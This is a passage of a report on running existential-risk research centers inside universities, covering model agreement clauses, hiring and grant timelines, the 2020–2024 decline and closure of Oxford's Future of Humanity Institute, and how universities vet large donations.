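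The best evidence would be a list of projects that researchers proposed but did not carry out, with the reasons. Minutes of CSER's management board and early drafts of grant applications might contain some of this. Interviews with former staff would also help, particularly if several took up subjects elsewhere that they had felt unable to study at Cambridge. Comparing CSER's best papers with FHI's would be less useful. FHI started seven years earlier, had a well-known philosopher as its director and later received a much larger gift, so differences in quality could have many causes.

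For now, the most convincing claim is that CSER's first executive director had little power over its direction, since he says so himself. The claim that Cambridge took away the center's independence remains unproven. Habryka's claim that the centers did more harm than good has the least support, because he would have to show that they made AI policy or research worse.

### Terms to settle before signing

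A founder can prevent some of these problems with a written agreement. But a center is not a separate legal entity, so an agreement between its director and a head of department is only a promise between two university employees, and the next head may ignore it. The terms will be harder to ignore if a donor or an outside charity signs them with the university as part of a gift agreement. Since universities such as Oxford don't let donors keep control of a gift, the terms should commit the university to a procedure rather than give the donor a vote. A lawyer would need to adapt any sample wording to local rules.

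The agreement should say who appoints the director and what the director can decide. Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience suggests that the director's powers matter as much as the appointment. Because Connelly left early, it should also say what happens to the rest of a director's salary if the director leaves before the term ends.

> A five-person panel will choose the director, with two members from the School, two from the center's board and one outside expert on extreme risks. The director decides what the center studies. The board can overrule the director only by a majority vote and must give its reasons in writing. If a director leaves early, the remaining salary money will pay for a successor.

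Approval of other hires needs its own clause, because a host can delay a post that a donor has already paid for. The clause should limit the grounds for refusal and set a deadline. It can also address the volcanologist's problem by requiring that the panel include people from the right discipline.

> The director may fill any post for which the center has outside money. The head of the institute may object within ten working days, but only if the money is insufficient or the appointment would break university rules. At least two members of the hiring panel will work in the candidate's field.

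Funders and universities often disagree about overhead. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent suffering on a huge scale, caps university overhead at 10% of a project's direct costs, according to its *CLR Fund*. That is £20,000 on a project with direct costs of £200,000. If the host wants 25%, or £50,000, someone has to cover the remaining £30,000. A founder should agree on a rate with the host before applying for grants and get a list of what the host will provide in return.

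> The university will charge 15% of direct costs. In return it will provide ten desks, payroll, accounts and help with visas. If a funder will not pay the full 15%, the head of the School will decide within two weeks whether to accept the grant. The university will not raise the rate during a grant.

Regular reviews let a university check whether a center still deserves its space, and a fixed timetable stops officials from calling a review just because they have fallen out with the director. The center also needs enough notice to finish its projects; University College London gave its Institute of Advanced Studies about five months' notice. CSER's move to a new institute shows why the agreement should also cover reorganizations. Otherwise, a new host might claim that the old promises no longer apply.

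> The School will review the center in its fifth year and every five years after that. It will send the center the criteria a year in advance, and at least two of the five reviewers will be experts on extreme risks. The university will give 18 months' notice before closing the center. This agreement will still apply if the university moves the center to another department or institute.

Few founders think about who owns the name and website, but both become valuable if the center succeeds. GovAI kept its name when it left Oxford, so people who knew its earlier work could still find it. A closed center's papers also need to stay online, because other researchers will keep citing them.

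> The university owns its own name and logo. The founders own the rest of the center's name and may use it elsewhere if the center leaves or closes. The university will keep the center's website and papers online for at least ten years after that, and will give the founders a complete copy.

The last clause should cover unspent money and staff. A founder can't assume that unspent gifts will move with the researchers to a new institution. Doctoral students are especially vulnerable because they need both a supervisor and a university that can award their degree.

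> If the center closes, the university will first use its unspent gifts to pay staff until their contracts end and to support doctoral students until they finish. It will find each student a new supervisor. It will then transfer any remaining money to a charity named in this agreement, for the same kind of research, if the law and the terms of the gifts allow it.

The founder should choose that charity at the beginning, while relations with the university are still good, because the two sides may not agree on much by the time the center closes.

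## Hiring, contracts and spending when the research moves fast

Even with a good agreement, a center has to use the university's ordinary procedures to hire people and spend money. These take weeks or months, which is a bigger problem for research on AI than for most subjects. Suppose a funder has offered a center two years of funding to test whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can get around the controls companies place on them. The center needs one new researcher and a lot of computing power.

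### Filling the post

The director first shows the department that the post is needed and funded. The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* guidance requires enough money for the whole contract before a department appoints anyone. One Oxford department also asks for the funder's letter of award before advertising, according to the university's *Recruitment* page. These checks protect the researcher from losing a salary halfway through the contract and the department from having to pay it.

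The director then writes a job description, and a central team uses it to give the post a grade, which sets the salary range. Grading makes it harder to pay two people differently for the same work, but it also limits what a rich center can offer. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI's donors were generous, but salaries for its new hires still had to fit Oxford's pay structure. A center that wants a machine-learning researcher may be competing with AI companies that have no such limit.

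Oxford recommends advertising jobs for two to four weeks, which gives people the director doesn't know a chance at a job that might otherwise go to a friend. The department should also consider university staff whose contracts are ending.

A panel of existing staff, sometimes with an outside expert, then chooses whom to interview and recommends one candidate to the head of department. The panel should include at least one man and one woman, and its chair must have trained in fair selection within the past four years. Having several members makes it harder for one person's prejudices to decide the outcome. *Recruitment Process*, a guide from another part of Oxford, the Nuffield Division of Clinical Laboratory Sciences, warns that the panel must keep careful notes because applicants can ask to see them under freedom of information law.

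One of FHI's first appointments shows why outsiders are useful on a hiring panel. Sandberg and Bostrom had belonged to the same online community of people interested in radically improving human biology. Faculty staff interviewed Sandberg before FHI hired him, so the decision did not rest on Bostrom's opinion alone.

If the successful candidate needs a visa, the university must check that the job qualifies, that the vacancy is genuine and that the candidate has the qualifications in the job description. A careless application could endanger the license that lets the university employ its other foreign staff. Before the job starts, administrators also collect references and confirm that the person is allowed to work in Britain.

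These steps were much harder for senior staff at FHI. Sandberg says it was "nearly impossible" to arrange senior hires whose home discipline belonged to a faculty other than philosophy. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them when they retired 40 years later. But FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty didn't refuse everyone from outside its subject. It may have worried more about senior posts because they usually last longer, and a philosophy faculty would have little use for a professor of biology if FHI closed.

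### Taking the money and spending it

The grant usually goes through several university offices. Contract staff or lawyers look for terms that would let the funder own the results, delay publication or make the university pay if something goes wrong. Finance staff then open an account for the grant so that an auditor can check what the center spent it on. For large purchases, such as computing power, the university may ask for quotes from several suppliers, which makes it harder for a researcher to favor a friend's company.

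FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get a small grant into FHI's account at the Faculty of Philosophy after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, that is almost 26 hours of work. Sandberg doesn't say what the emails were about, so some may have dealt with FHI's own mistakes. But since the university had already approved the grant, it is hard to see what risk could have justified so much work.

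The faculty had some reason to watch FHI's spending. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

A more serious case arose during the Covid pandemic. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the first wave and reached 10,000 users a day. He wanted to add longer-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered a grant. Ough reports that Oxford found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and that the expansion never happened.

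Oxford's guidance on contractors suggests one possible difficulty. A department can't treat people as self-employed just because they prefer it. It has to work out their status under both employment law and tax law, and a mistake could be expensive. This precaution is sensible, but Kulveit needed to hire people before the second wave arrived.

Oxford and the funder's vetting rules were both obstacles. Kulveit also tried to take the money, about $100,000, through a charity, but the funder could not pay a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have been too slow and costly for such a small grant. A new independent nonprofit might have had the same problem.

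### A calendar for a two-year project

The Nuffield Division of Clinical Laboratory Sciences publishes timings for most of the hiring process. It allows ten days for central staff to create a post, four weeks for the advertisement, three days to shortlist candidates and a week to arrange interviews. In Oxford's model timeline, the contract goes out a week later. Most people at the relevant grades must then give their current employer three months' notice.

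The calendar below uses these figures. The timings for the grant are assumptions, as are all those for the nonprofit, including the 13 weeks' notice, which the researcher would probably have to give before joining either host. The calendar also assumes that visas, background checks and computing orders can all go ahead during the notice period.

| Stage | University | Independent nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
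| Agree the grant terms and open an account | 6 weeks (assumed) | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| Approve and grade the post | 2 weeks (published) | 1 week (assumed) |
| Advertise | 4 weeks (published) | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| Shortlist and interview | 2 weeks (published, rounded up) | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| Send the contract | 1 week (published) | 1 week (assumed) |
| Wait for the researcher's notice to end | 13 weeks (published) | 13 weeks (assumed) |
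| **Total before work starts** | **28 weeks** | **21 weeks** |
| **Share of the two years** | **27%** | **20%** |

If a two-year grant starts when the funder awards it, the university researcher has only 76 weeks left after being hired. Oxford needs money for the whole contract, so the center can only offer a job of less than 18 months, which will put some candidates off. The funder can avoid the short contract by starting the two years on the researcher's first day, although the results will still arrive late.

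The notice period accounts for almost half of the university's delay, and a nonprofit has to wait for it too. The university takes only seven weeks longer than the nonprofit, and four of those weeks come from the assumptions about the grant. The true gap could be larger, because the Oxford department that asks for a letter of award says recruitment can take up to 12 weeks from the first request, while the calendar allows nine weeks for the same steps. Other universities may be quicker, at least at the start. The University of Essex's *Recruitment timelines* page allows five working days between receiving the complete paperwork and publishing an advertisement.

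Hiring a foreign researcher could also narrow the gap between the nonprofit and the university. If the nonprofit needed eight weeks to get a sponsor license and the researcher then needed eight more to get a visa, the wait would be three weeks longer than the notice period. The nonprofit would then be only four weeks ahead of the university.

A director can save more time by naming the researcher in the grant application. The Nuffield Division of Clinical Laboratory Sciences does not advertise posts for people named on grants. Skipping the advertisement and interviews would cut the university's total to 22 weeks, one week more than the nonprofit's. But nobody else could apply, so this works best when the project depends on one person's skills.

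A university's normal administrative timetable is a weak reason to avoid it as a host. FHI's worst delays came from cases that didn't fit the timetable, or from a lack of people to do the paperwork. It never spent a large part of its £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which Sandberg blames on the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and the hiring freezes that followed. Before choosing a host, a founder should ask how long the university's slowest recent hires and grants took, and why.

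### Fixed-term contracts

FHI gave its researchers renewable contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says firing people at Oxford was "basically impossible", so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates and part with those who did not fit. He estimates that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. He also thinks the contracts selected for people who loved the work more than they wanted a career. The contracts may have put off equally good researchers who had children or a mortgage.

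Universities have reasons to be wary of relying on fixed-term contracts. Under British law, letting a fixed-term contract run out counts as dismissing the employee. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* procedure lets a department end a post because the project or its funding has finished. But if the real reason is poor performance, the department has to follow the same process as it would for permanent staff, so a director can't simply wait for the contract to expire.

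From 1 January 2027, most employees in England, Scotland and Wales will need six months' service, rather than two years, to claim unfair dismissal, according to the UK government's *Unfair dismissal rights* page. Tribunals will also be able to award unlimited compensation, which is one reason Wonkhe's *What the Employment Rights Act 2025 means for higher education* urges universities to review their fixed-term contracts. Someone on a two-year contract at a center like FHI will be able to claim unfair dismissal for most of their time there.

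Employees who have spent four years on successive fixed-term contracts automatically become permanent unless the employer has a good business reason to prevent it, according to the UK government's *Fixed-term employment contracts* guide. A researcher with a three-year contract and a two-year extension would pass the four-year mark.

A temporary research grant can be a good enough reason for a short contract. But the University of Oxford's *Contract type* guidance warns that this reason gets weaker each time a funder renews the grant, because the university can no longer say it expected the work to stop. A center that keeps winning grants may therefore find short contracts harder to justify than one that struggles to raise money.

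In 2008 an employment tribunal ruled that the University of Aberdeen could not refuse Andrew Ball a permanent contract just because his outside funding was short-term (Newman, 2008, *Historic win for fixed-term employee*). Ball, a zoology researcher, had worked there for nine years on three contracts tied to such funding. The ruling did not end the use of successive fixed-term contracts. Oxford employed one scientist on them from 2003 to 2019, according to a judgment of the Employment Appeal Tribunal.

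As a compromise, Oxford also has open-ended contracts that depend on outside funding. Departments can use them for many research posts when the work is central to their plans and the money is likely to continue. Researchers no longer need a new contract every few years, but the department takes on more responsibility. If the funding ends, the department may have to help researchers look for other jobs in the university and pay redundancy to those with at least two years' service. A philosophy faculty probably has few other jobs for AI researchers, so it has good reason to hesitate before offering these contracts.

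Fixed-term contracts can also reduce the time available for research at the end of a project. Oxford departments must warn staff at least three months before a contract expires, and staff may take time off to look for another job. In the calendar above, the researcher would get that warning after about 63 weeks of work.

### The case for taking time

Oxford defends slow hiring in its guidance, warning that "Bias can occur if recruitments are hurried". It advises panels to leave a decision until the next day if necessary, because one appointment can affect a department for years. This argument is even stronger for a small center. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, so one bad appointment would have wasted a third of those posts.

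But slow hiring is not always fair. Sandberg says Oxford's insistence on conventional academic backgrounds practically stopped FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. A university can relax such requirements without giving up open advertisements or trained panels. Founders who want a wider range of candidates should therefore argue for different requirements, because a shorter advertising period would do little for people who aren't eligible to apply.

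Research ethics can justify a delay too. If the project tested whether an AI agent could trick members of the public into revealing their passwords, an ethics committee would need to check how the researchers planned to protect participants, because volunteers can't easily judge the risks themselves. The director could ask for approval during the new researcher's notice period, so the review doesn't have to delay the project.

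### Questions that can wait

A 28-week delay matters more if the question will soon be out of date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026. It did so in April. If the center had won its grant on 1 January 2026, its researcher would have arrived in mid-July, three months too late to study AI before it reached that level.

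Some forecasts went out of date even faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. By 5 March, seven weeks later, the ones about software already seemed "much too conservative", she wrote (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Oxford's model timeline takes about as long to get from an advertisement to a contract.

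Forecasters do not always miss by so much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, were 20 percentage points too low. Even with an accurate forecast, a two-year project that began in January 2025 and relied on FrontierMath to compare the best models would have had little left to measure by its last few months.

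Other questions stay relevant much longer. Bostrom began the work that became *Superintelligence* in 2009 and published the book in 2014. It was not obsolete by then because it was about machines that nobody had built yet. The argument about mistakes in calculations of particle accelerator risks is as useful now as when FHI's researchers published it in 2010. Questions about what people owe to future generations, or who should pay when an AI system causes harm, are also unlikely to become outdated while a university hires someone to study them.

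Many projects combine both kinds of question. In the center's study of AI agents, a particular model's score may be out of date within months, but a good method for testing agents could also work on later models. The center should therefore promise in its grant application to test the best models available when the work begins, instead of naming the current ones. It can also ask for money to repeat the tests every six months, and choose a researcher who can design new tests when the old ones become too easy. If the results would be useful only within the next few months, the director should have the staff and spending approvals in place before applying for the grant.

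## How Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute fell out

FHI worked within Oxford's slow procedures for about 15 years before a freeze stopped most of its hiring. The reasons matter to anyone who wants to found or host a similar center, but almost all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Oxford has issued only two short statements about the closure and has never explained it in detail. Sandberg warns at the start of his history that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough, a journalist, interviewed many former staff and sent the university detailed questions, but received only a statement it had already released. His article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

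### From three researchers to forty staff

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom, a junior researcher in the Faculty of Philosophy, asked the university's fundraising office for a small part of it. He got enough to employ a few people for three years.

FHI had little money for its first decade. The Martin School gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on the risk models that insurers share, and private donors gave about £0.8 million. Together, these sums came to roughly £400,000 a year up to 2016.

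Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic duties. None of them had to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. This helped FHI attract unusual people, but it gave the faculty's philosophers few reasons to meet them. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" the institute. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

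Donors became much more generous after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1.6 million in 2017, mainly for reserves and new staff. In 2018, Open Philanthropy made a gift of up to £13.3 million, which it planned to pay over three years. FHI could have received about 11 times as much per year as it had per year in its first decade.

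Open Philanthropy then recommended more money for new places: $939,263 for doctoral students in February 2020, and £1.3 million that May to hire more people for the Research Scholars Programme, FHI's two-year scheme for young researchers.

FHI started with a director and three researchers and grew to about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, at its peak just before the pandemic. Staff squeezed desks into every available space, and people had to stand at research meetings. Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it. But the faculty's administrators still had to process FHI's appointments and grants, and a large part of the 2018 gift remained unspent.

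### Small quarrels

FHI and the faculty had been arguing about administration long before the big grants arrived. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh joined FHI as a manager in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked whatever they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them were possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had caused the administrator a lot of extra work. Once the meetings began, he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines.

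Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks many of FHI's other battles were just as unnecessary. He remembers Bostrom being stubborn about small matters like fonts and cups, and refusing to follow procedures that would hardly have affected the research. In his view, a center with strange ideas should be easy to deal with in other ways, so that it still has some goodwill when it needs to defend those ideas.

The university reproved FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for traveling without risk assessments. These were minor offenses, but a university has reason to care about them. If a researcher gets hurt abroad, for example, the university may have to show that it considered the dangers. Other rules were harder to defend, such as the one that barred staff from the nap room in FHI's last office building, which it shared with several charities.

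Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after the faculty got a new chair in 2018. The chair declined to comment. Bostrom also remembers a change, and says that by 2019 or 2020 there were "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures".

In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute in a shared online document and voted on them. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), many people suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and one of the more specific suggestions was a hiring freeze. Someone also worried that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had little effect on the outside world. Ough's source pointed out that this document, too, seems to have stayed private and had little effect.

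### The freeze

The hiring freeze began in late 2020, and FHI also had to stop raising money. It isn't clear who made the decision. Sandberg and the closing statement on FHI's website both attribute it to the faculty, while Ough says the university imposed the hiring freeze. The difference matters because FHI could have asked the university to overrule a faculty, but would have had nobody in Oxford to appeal to if the university's leaders had made the decision.

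Nobody has published the reasons either. Many universities cut back on hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic, so FHI's freeze may have begun partly to save money. But that would not explain why FHI had to stop raising money, or why the restrictions lasted for years. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that Oxford meant to throttle the institute. A less hostile explanation is that the faculty was already struggling to process donor-funded posts and did not want FHI to promise more.

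FHI sometimes negotiated permission to hire despite the freeze, and Open Philanthropy lists a $3.1 million grant for FHI's research scholars under 2021. Either the ban on fundraising had exceptions too, or the funder expected the ban to end.

A hiring freeze damages a center like FHI more than an ordinary department, because most of FHI's researchers were on short contracts. A center with 40 people on staggered three-year contracts would lose about 13 people a year if it couldn't renew or replace any of them, and would have nobody left after three years. A philosophy department full of permanent lecturers would hardly shrink in that time. Sandberg (2024), in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". GovAI, which had grown into FHI's largest team, left in 2021. By June 2022, FHI had no more staff than in 2017.

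FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this appeal was badly received. He gives no date for it, so it could have been a response to the freeze or one of its causes. The appeal was risky because Oxford's leaders may have felt that a donor was telling them how to run a department. It also bypassed the faculty officials who handled FHI's contracts and would have to keep working with the institute.

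FHI's staff were also frustrated with Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said Bostrom delegated poorly and put little effort into communicating with staff. He also thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed FHI.

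Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty, so the officials who were restricting FHI could read a senior FHI researcher's account of how badly its director managed it. Bostrom told Ough that Cotton-Barratt had meant well, but that the letter "set us back administratively by about a year".

The remaining administrators were overworked. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at FHI, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

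### Plans to save the institute

FHI's senior staff discussed several ways to save the institute during these years. One was to hire a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom continued to lead the research. This would have addressed much of Cotton-Barratt's criticism. But FHI would probably have needed the faculty's permission to make the hire, and the chief executive could not have lifted the freeze without the faculty's help.

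FHI also talked to the Faculty of Physics about moving there. Its staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging this plan, but they have not published any evidence. Physics may have had its own doubts about taking on an institute that studied ethics and the distant future and was known for being difficult.

Another idea was for FHI to join one of Oxford's colleges, which are legally separate from the university and employ their own staff. This could have let FHI leave the faculty while keeping its connection with Oxford. The college would have had to find rooms and administrators for the institute, and there is no sign that any college made an offer.

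The last option was to leave Oxford. Staff were reluctant because they valued the university's name. By then, though, FHI was famous in its own field and probably needed that name less than it had in 2005. GovAI had already left Oxford and remained visible.

FHI's prospects got worse in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning large gifts for work on the long-term future, and some FHI staff had visited his group in the Bahamas that summer.

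### The 1996 email

Two months later FHI had a scandal of its own, over a message Bostrom had written in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. He sent it to an online mailing list about science and future technology, during a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" as an example of a blunt style he liked, and wrote that he thought it was true. He added that this did not mean he disliked black people or thought it right to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to show how he thought most people would interpret the sentence.

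Émile P. Torres found the email. Torres had once supported longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, but had become a critic of it. Bostrom learned that someone was searching the archive and published the email himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it "disgusting" and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He said he had first apologized within 24 hours of sending it.

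The apology caused a second argument. Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability, but he left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes also contributed to differences between groups. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that support for eugenics lay behind longtermism. Bostrom wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, though he favored letting parents make wide use of genetic screening. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

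Oxford began an investigation. A spokesperson told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the university and the faculty condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The university suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but Ough heard that officials refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director. So for about seven months, FHI had nobody who could negotiate its future.

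The university gave Bostrom its findings on 10 August 2023. According to the extract he has published, it told him that it did not consider him "to be a racist" or believe that he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He then returned to his official duties.

### The closure

A few months later, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April. Bostrom told Ough that he felt relieved, because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

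Oxford explained little about the closure in its two public statements. The Oxford Times printed one, which was about reviewing research structures. The philosophy blog Daily Nous obtained the other, in which Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked FHI's researchers for their contribution. That statement appears in a LessWrong discussion, *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*.

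Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately explained the decision by saying it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email had anything to do with it, the university said it had not. Both answers are known only through Bostrom, although Oxford has not contradicted him.

### What the dates rule out

Toby Ord organized a farewell at a pub, where he told his colleagues that FHI's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Former staff and their friends still disagree about which cause mattered most.

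Sandberg and Bostrom mainly blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation", and Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times quoted. They have good evidence that the procedures were slow, such as the 308 emails about one small grant. But Oxford was presumably slow in 2006 too, and FHI survived and grew for many years. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, outlasted FHI by 15 months. If the faculty added new rules for FHI around 2019, as Bostrom says, then bureaucracy was how it restricted the institute, and its reasons for doing so still need explaining.

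Ó hÉigeartaigh mostly blames how Bostrom managed the relationship with the faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own monthly meetings with the administrator are the best evidence that FHI could have avoided some of its problems, because the administrator became much more helpful even though the rules stayed the same. But he worked at FHI for only four years, when it was small and had few large grants. Monthly meetings might not have been enough for an institute with 40 staff and a new faculty chair.

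Cotton-Barratt's letter helps fill that gap because he stayed until after the freeze began and made a similar criticism. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who also thinks much of FHI's work was poor, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a highly political setting.

Sandberg, who is much more sympathetic to Bostrom, admits some of the same faults in a list of FHI's failures. He says the institute did not put enough effort into university politics and personal relationships to build a stable partnership with the faculty. It also made serious mistakes several times when writing to other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He recommends finding friendly people inside the university to help with this. The last failure on his list is that FHI kept its informal way of working for too long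 as it grew.

Others think this account is too kind to Oxford. A former FHI administrator who dealt with the university for three and a half years praises Ó hÉigeartaigh's work but divides the blame differently. The administrator remembers being caught between two hostile sides. Habryka, the critic of the Cambridge centers, thought Oxford had bullied FHI and that the institute should have threatened to leave much earlier. After talking to some former FHI staff, he accepted that the institute's lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had also done a lot of harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees that Oxford behaved very badly at times. He compares the later years to a failing marriage, in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light.

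A third explanation is that FHI outgrew its host. Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of small holes where odd fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". This explanation best fits the dates of the freeze, since FHI expanded quickly between 2017 and 2019 and the restrictions followed in 2020. It also matches the reason Oxford gave Bostrom. One LessWrong commenter had heard that GovAI and the Research Scholars Programme caused much of the trouble by hiring many junior people, which the university disliked. Another replied that this was misleading or only a small part of the story.

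FHI's aims also moved away from the faculty's as it grew. Some of the conventional papers its researchers wrote when money was short must have looked like normal philosophy. Open Philanthropy's grants removed the need for such papers, which made FHI less useful to the faculty, while also giving the faculty's administrators far more work.

Size can't fully explain the falling-out, because by mid-2022 FHI was as small as it had been in 2017, when the faculty could evidently cope with it. The faculty could have kept FHI at that size and let it replace people who left. It could also have asked a donor to pay for more administrators, and Open Philanthropy had good reason to agree, since its money was going unspent. But by then the faculty and FHI may not have trusted each other enough to make such a deal.

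The faculty doesn't seem to have objected to the subject itself. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, for what it called "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough notes that the lab had entirely new staff and treated classical philosophy with much more respect.

Some people suspect that Oxford closed FHI to protect its reputation. The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so neither can have caused it. They could still have influenced the closure, since the faculty decided not to renew the contracts only a few months after the investigation ended, and an official who was already tired of FHI would have had one more reason to close it. The university denied this to Bostrom, but it had just cleared him and would probably have denied it even if it were true. The scandals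 may also have discouraged anyone else in Oxford from hosting the institute.

Most likely, FHI's growth led to the freeze, and years of bad relations left the institute with few friends in the university who would help end the freeze. The reputational problems came too late to be the main cause, though they may have made the faculty's final decision easier.

### Warning signs and the last cheap exit

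A director in Bostrom's position could have foreseen most of this. The table lists the main warning signs and a reasonable response to each.

| Date | Warning sign | What the director could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Staff treat the faculty's head of administration as an enemy | Meet the administrator every month, and make sure the meetings continue when the manager who started them leaves |
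| 2018 | A new chair takes over, and a record gift depends on hiring | Before accepting the gift, agree how many people the faculty can hire each year and offer to pay for extra administrators |
| 2019 | Staff predict a hiring freeze | Ask the main donor whether it would support the institute outside Oxford, and draw up a plan to leave |
| Late 2020 | The freeze begins | Set a deadline for lifting it, and leave if the deadline passes |
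| August 2021 | A senior researcher resigns and criticizes the director's handling of the university | Let somebody else manage the institute and speak to the faculty |
| June 2022 | The head of operations leaves, and the faculty provides only part-time cover | Help the remaining staff and students find other hosts |

FHI could probably still have left Oxford without losing much until the freeze began in late 2020. It had about 40 staff in 2019, so a new organization could have started with whole teams instead of a few remaining staff. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy, was still adding money and had made part of its 2018 gift depend on future hiring. Open Philanthropy might have been willing to pay that part to a new nonprofit, but Oxford was entitled to keep whatever it had already received. FTX and the email had not yet damaged anyone's reputation.

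Even then, leaving would have been difficult. Doctoral students would have had to stay at Oxford, foreign researchers would have needed new visa sponsors, and some staff might have refused to give up an Oxford post. These difficulties remained after 2020, while FHI had fewer people to take with it each year.

Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. That would have been hard to defend at the time, because FHI had more staff and money than ever, *The Precipice* was about to come out, and the freeze was still only a suggestion in a shared document.

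## Vetting gifts from technology and cryptocurrency fortunes

FHI and its faculty argued mostly about gifts that Oxford had already accepted, but a university also has to decide which gifts to accept. Its staff carry out due diligence by checking who a donor is, where the money came from and what risks come with accepting it. These checks matter a lot to existential-risk centers because many of their biggest donors made their fortunes recently in software, AI or cryptocurrency.

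### A £2 million offer at three universities

If the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange offered a center £2 million to pay researchers for four years, the center's director could not accept it. Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), even a head of department may accept at most £100,000. The limit covers everything a donor has given to the same department, so two gifts of £60,000 would exceed it. Larger gifts need the vice-chancellor's approval.

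Cambridge's Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs advises the vice-chancellor on gifts of £4 million or more, and on smaller ones "likely to give rise to significant public interest". A smaller offer from a cryptocurrency founder could easily qualify. Fundraisers, including center directors, should consult the committee before they approach a controversial donor, even informally.

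At Oxford, the offer would go to the Committee to Review Donations and Research Funding, which assesses gifts above £1 million and riskier gifts of any size, according to Cherwell's *Lack of transparency*. About 700 organizations can skip this review for gifts of up to £5 million. Oxford won't name most of them, so a center's director has to ask whether a regular donor is exempt.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the provost chairs the Gift Acceptance Committee. Its members include two professors, and it usually meets once a month, according to MIT. Senior staff review smaller gifts and refer any that worry them to the committee. The committee also reviews gifts from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, as MIT's *Elevated-risk review process* (2024) shows. Only people with an MIT account can read the full gift policy, so donors cannot easily find the exact thresholds.

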